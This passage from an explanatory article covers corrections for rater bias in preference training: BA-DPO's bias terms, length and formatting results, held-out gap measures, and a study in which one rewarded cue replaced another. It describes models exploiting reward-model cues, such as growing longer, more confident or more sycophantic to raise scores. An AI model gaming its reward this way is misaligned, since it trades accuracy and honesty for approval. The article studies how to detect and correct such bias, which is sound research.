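As before, u is DPO's score gap and δ is 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the language model and the biases at the same time. If every θ is zero, the formula is ordinary DPO.

The correction changes how much the model learns from each vote. DPO scales each learning step by a weight, σ(−u), which is large when the model gives the vote a low probability. BA-DPO uses σ(−u−b) instead, where b is the added bias term. A vote that the rater's bias already predicts gets a smaller weight, so it changes the model less. The table shows the weights at the start of training, when u is 0, for a rater with a bias of 0.99 towards long answers.

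| Vote | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer beats short one | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Both answers long, or neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Short answer beats long one | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Suppose this rater compares 100 pairs of one long and one short answer and picks the long one 73 times. In DPO, those 73 votes push the model towards longer answers with a total weight of 36.5, and the other 27 push it towards shorter ones with a total weight of 13.5. In BA-DPO, each group has a total weight of 19.7, so the two cancel out. The model still learns from other differences between the chosen and rejected answers, such as a correct date.

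This cancellation happens only if training attributes the lean to the raters. The votes alone don't determine how much of an average lean is bias, so the outcome depends on where training begins. BA-DPO starts with every bias at zero and the language model unchanged. In the experiments, the bias terms then accounted for most of the shared lean before the language model did.

Ferrara and colleagues found that how they represented the biases affected how quickly this happened. If each of the 227 raters has a separate bias, each vote adjusts only one of them, and the average bias moves 227 times more slowly than a single shared bias would. They therefore used a shared average plus an individual deviation for each rater. A simpler version with one bias for everybody produced almost the same language model, because the model receives no information about who is voting and only the shared part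 can influence it. Projects that didn't record who cast each vote can therefore use the method too.

### Tests with planted biases and real raters

To test the method against known biases, Ferrara and colleagues had 60 simulated raters vote on answers signed with first names. They gave the raters an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards women's names and the same towards names common among Black Americans. Before training, the smaller of two language models signed with a woman's name 50% of the time. DPO raised that to 96%, and BA-DPO to 54 to 55%. Across both kinds of name and both models, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused.

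The estimates of each rater's bias were also accurate, correlating at 0.95 or more with the biases the researchers had planted. A manager could use them to see which raters are more biased. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the estimates as personal data.

The test on real votes used 30,847 judgments by MultiPref's 227 raters. They favored answers with markdown, the markup behind bold text and lists, almost as much as they favored much longer answers, with log-odds of winning of 0.98 and 0.99. The table shows the average answer length after training two models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

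| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 tokens | 310 tokens |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 344 |
| BA-DPO, individual biases | 335 | 347 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | 317 |

DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length in each case. Its shared bias settled at around 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. Both values are below the full advantage of 0.99, so the training treated the rest as quality.

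Raters favored formatting just as much, but DPO raised the smaller model's use of markdown only from 58% of answers to 62%, a change within the margin of error. The strength of a preference in the votes is evidently a poor guide to how much training will amplify it.

A method that balances disagreement between raters did not affect length. It reweights votes when groups of raters have different preferences, and these raters mostly agreed.

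Ferrara and colleagues report no loss of quality from BA-DPO, but their evidence is weak when the cue is length. They judged quality with another reward model whose scores rose with length, so its slightly lower score for the larger BA-DPO model could reflect either shorter answers or worse ones. They also used only one set of real votes and fairly small models.

### The held-out gap

Ferrara and colleagues checked whether the bias had gone by using the trained model's scores to predict votes they had set aside, since shorter answers don't necessarily mean a better correction. The held-out gap is the model's accuracy on pairs that differ in the cue minus its accuracy on pairs that don't. If it correctly predicts 73% of votes when one answer is much longer and 60% when the lengths are similar, the gap is 0.13. A model that has learned the raters' preference for longer answers can use length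 to help predict the first kind of vote, which makes the gap positive.

| Training | Gap, smaller model | Gap, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, individual biases | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | −0.040 | −0.038 |

R-DPO removed more of the added length than BA-DPO did, but its gap went below zero. Its scores predicted votes less accurately when the answers differed in length. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as over-correction. A model that has learned to prefer shorter answers will often score the shorter one higher when raters pick the longer one.

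That reading is plausible, but a small negative gap can also appear without over-correction. Suppose one answer in every pair is better by 1.0 in log-odds, raters have a bias of 1.0 towards the longer answer, and the better answer is longer in half of the pairs where lengths differ. An unbiased model always picks the better answer. It correctly predicts 73% of votes when the lengths match. When they differ, it correctly predicts 88% if the better answer is longer and 50% if it is shorter, which averages 69%. Its gap is −0.04, about the same as R-DPO's.

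The ideal gap would therefore be above zero if longer answers tended to be better. The measure works well for detecting a large bias, like the one that remained after DPO, but it can't distinguish a full correction from a slight over-correction. To check for over-correction, the developer can score pairs of answers that say the same thing at different lengths and see whether the model favours the shorter version.

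Developers have also over-corrected some reward models for length. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. An older model favored wordiness. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Removing the single direction in a model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers in both cases. The same technique helped with a bias against hedging but did little for sycophancy, which seems to be a more complex feature.

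### When one cue replaces another

Even a correction of the right size can backfire if the model finds another way to raise its score from the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for each token it wrote, and repeated each version four times.

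| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty also made the model's confidence less informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model stated higher confidence in the right one 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it.

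Hedges take up words, so a model that has to be brief will tend to drop them. The reward model may have encouraged this, since it was one of the five tested in *One Bias After Another*, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The trained model's own loss of accuracy is harder to explain. Shorter answers may have given it less room to work things out, in which case some of the loss came from brevity and not from a new tendency to sound confident.

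Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift from length to formatting when they used R-DPO at the strength that cut answers to 138 tokens. The smaller model then used markdown in 70% of answers, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. This is an extreme case, because answers that short suggest a model with wider problems. At the gentler setting, it used markdown in 63% of answers, too close to DPO's figure to count as a shift. In the test with signed names, correcting for only one of the two planted biases left the other in the model.

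Developers usually miss substitution because they test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Those answers were written before the correction, so they can't contain any new habit the correction encourages. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an over-correction, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

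A recheck of a published correction for length found that it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. That pooled figure doesn't measure length bias between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to choose between. On one benchmark, all four leading reward models favored the shorter of those answers after the correction. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction.

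Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved overall, but did not track how its other habits changed.

### Checks to run after a correction

The basic test is to train two models that differ only in whether the correction was applied, then compare their answers to the same new prompts. Each version needs several training runs, since chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect of a correction. If that is too expensive, the developer can generate several answers to each prompt with the starting model, score them using the reward models with and without the correction, and compare the top-scoring answers. This will miss changes in the model's writing that only develop with longer training.

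The comparison should cover more than the corrected cue. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and the markdown result is a good reason to add formatting. To test for sycophancy, some prompts should come from users who are wrong. If a second cue starts to grow, a method such as BA-DPO can correct for several declared cues at once.

Accuracy needs a separate test with open-ended questions. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points while scores on a multiple-choice exam did not change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 56% to 51%, a developer needs about 1,560 questions for each model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions.

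People should also compare the two models, but asking the original raters which they prefer would reintroduce the original bias. They may well choose the uncorrected model because its answers are longer or more flattering. It is better to have specialists verify the claims in each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and to ask intended users separately whether the answer was a suitable length.

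A correction that works for one language model may fail for another, even with the same reward model, because different models behave differently to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise testing with at least two starting models from different families. Developers should also repeat the checks with a weaker correction, since a penalty that ruins answers at full strength may be harmless at a quarter of that strength, as happened with R-DPO's penalty on formatting.

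Finally, someone has to read the answers and have the authority to delay a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and user trials look good.
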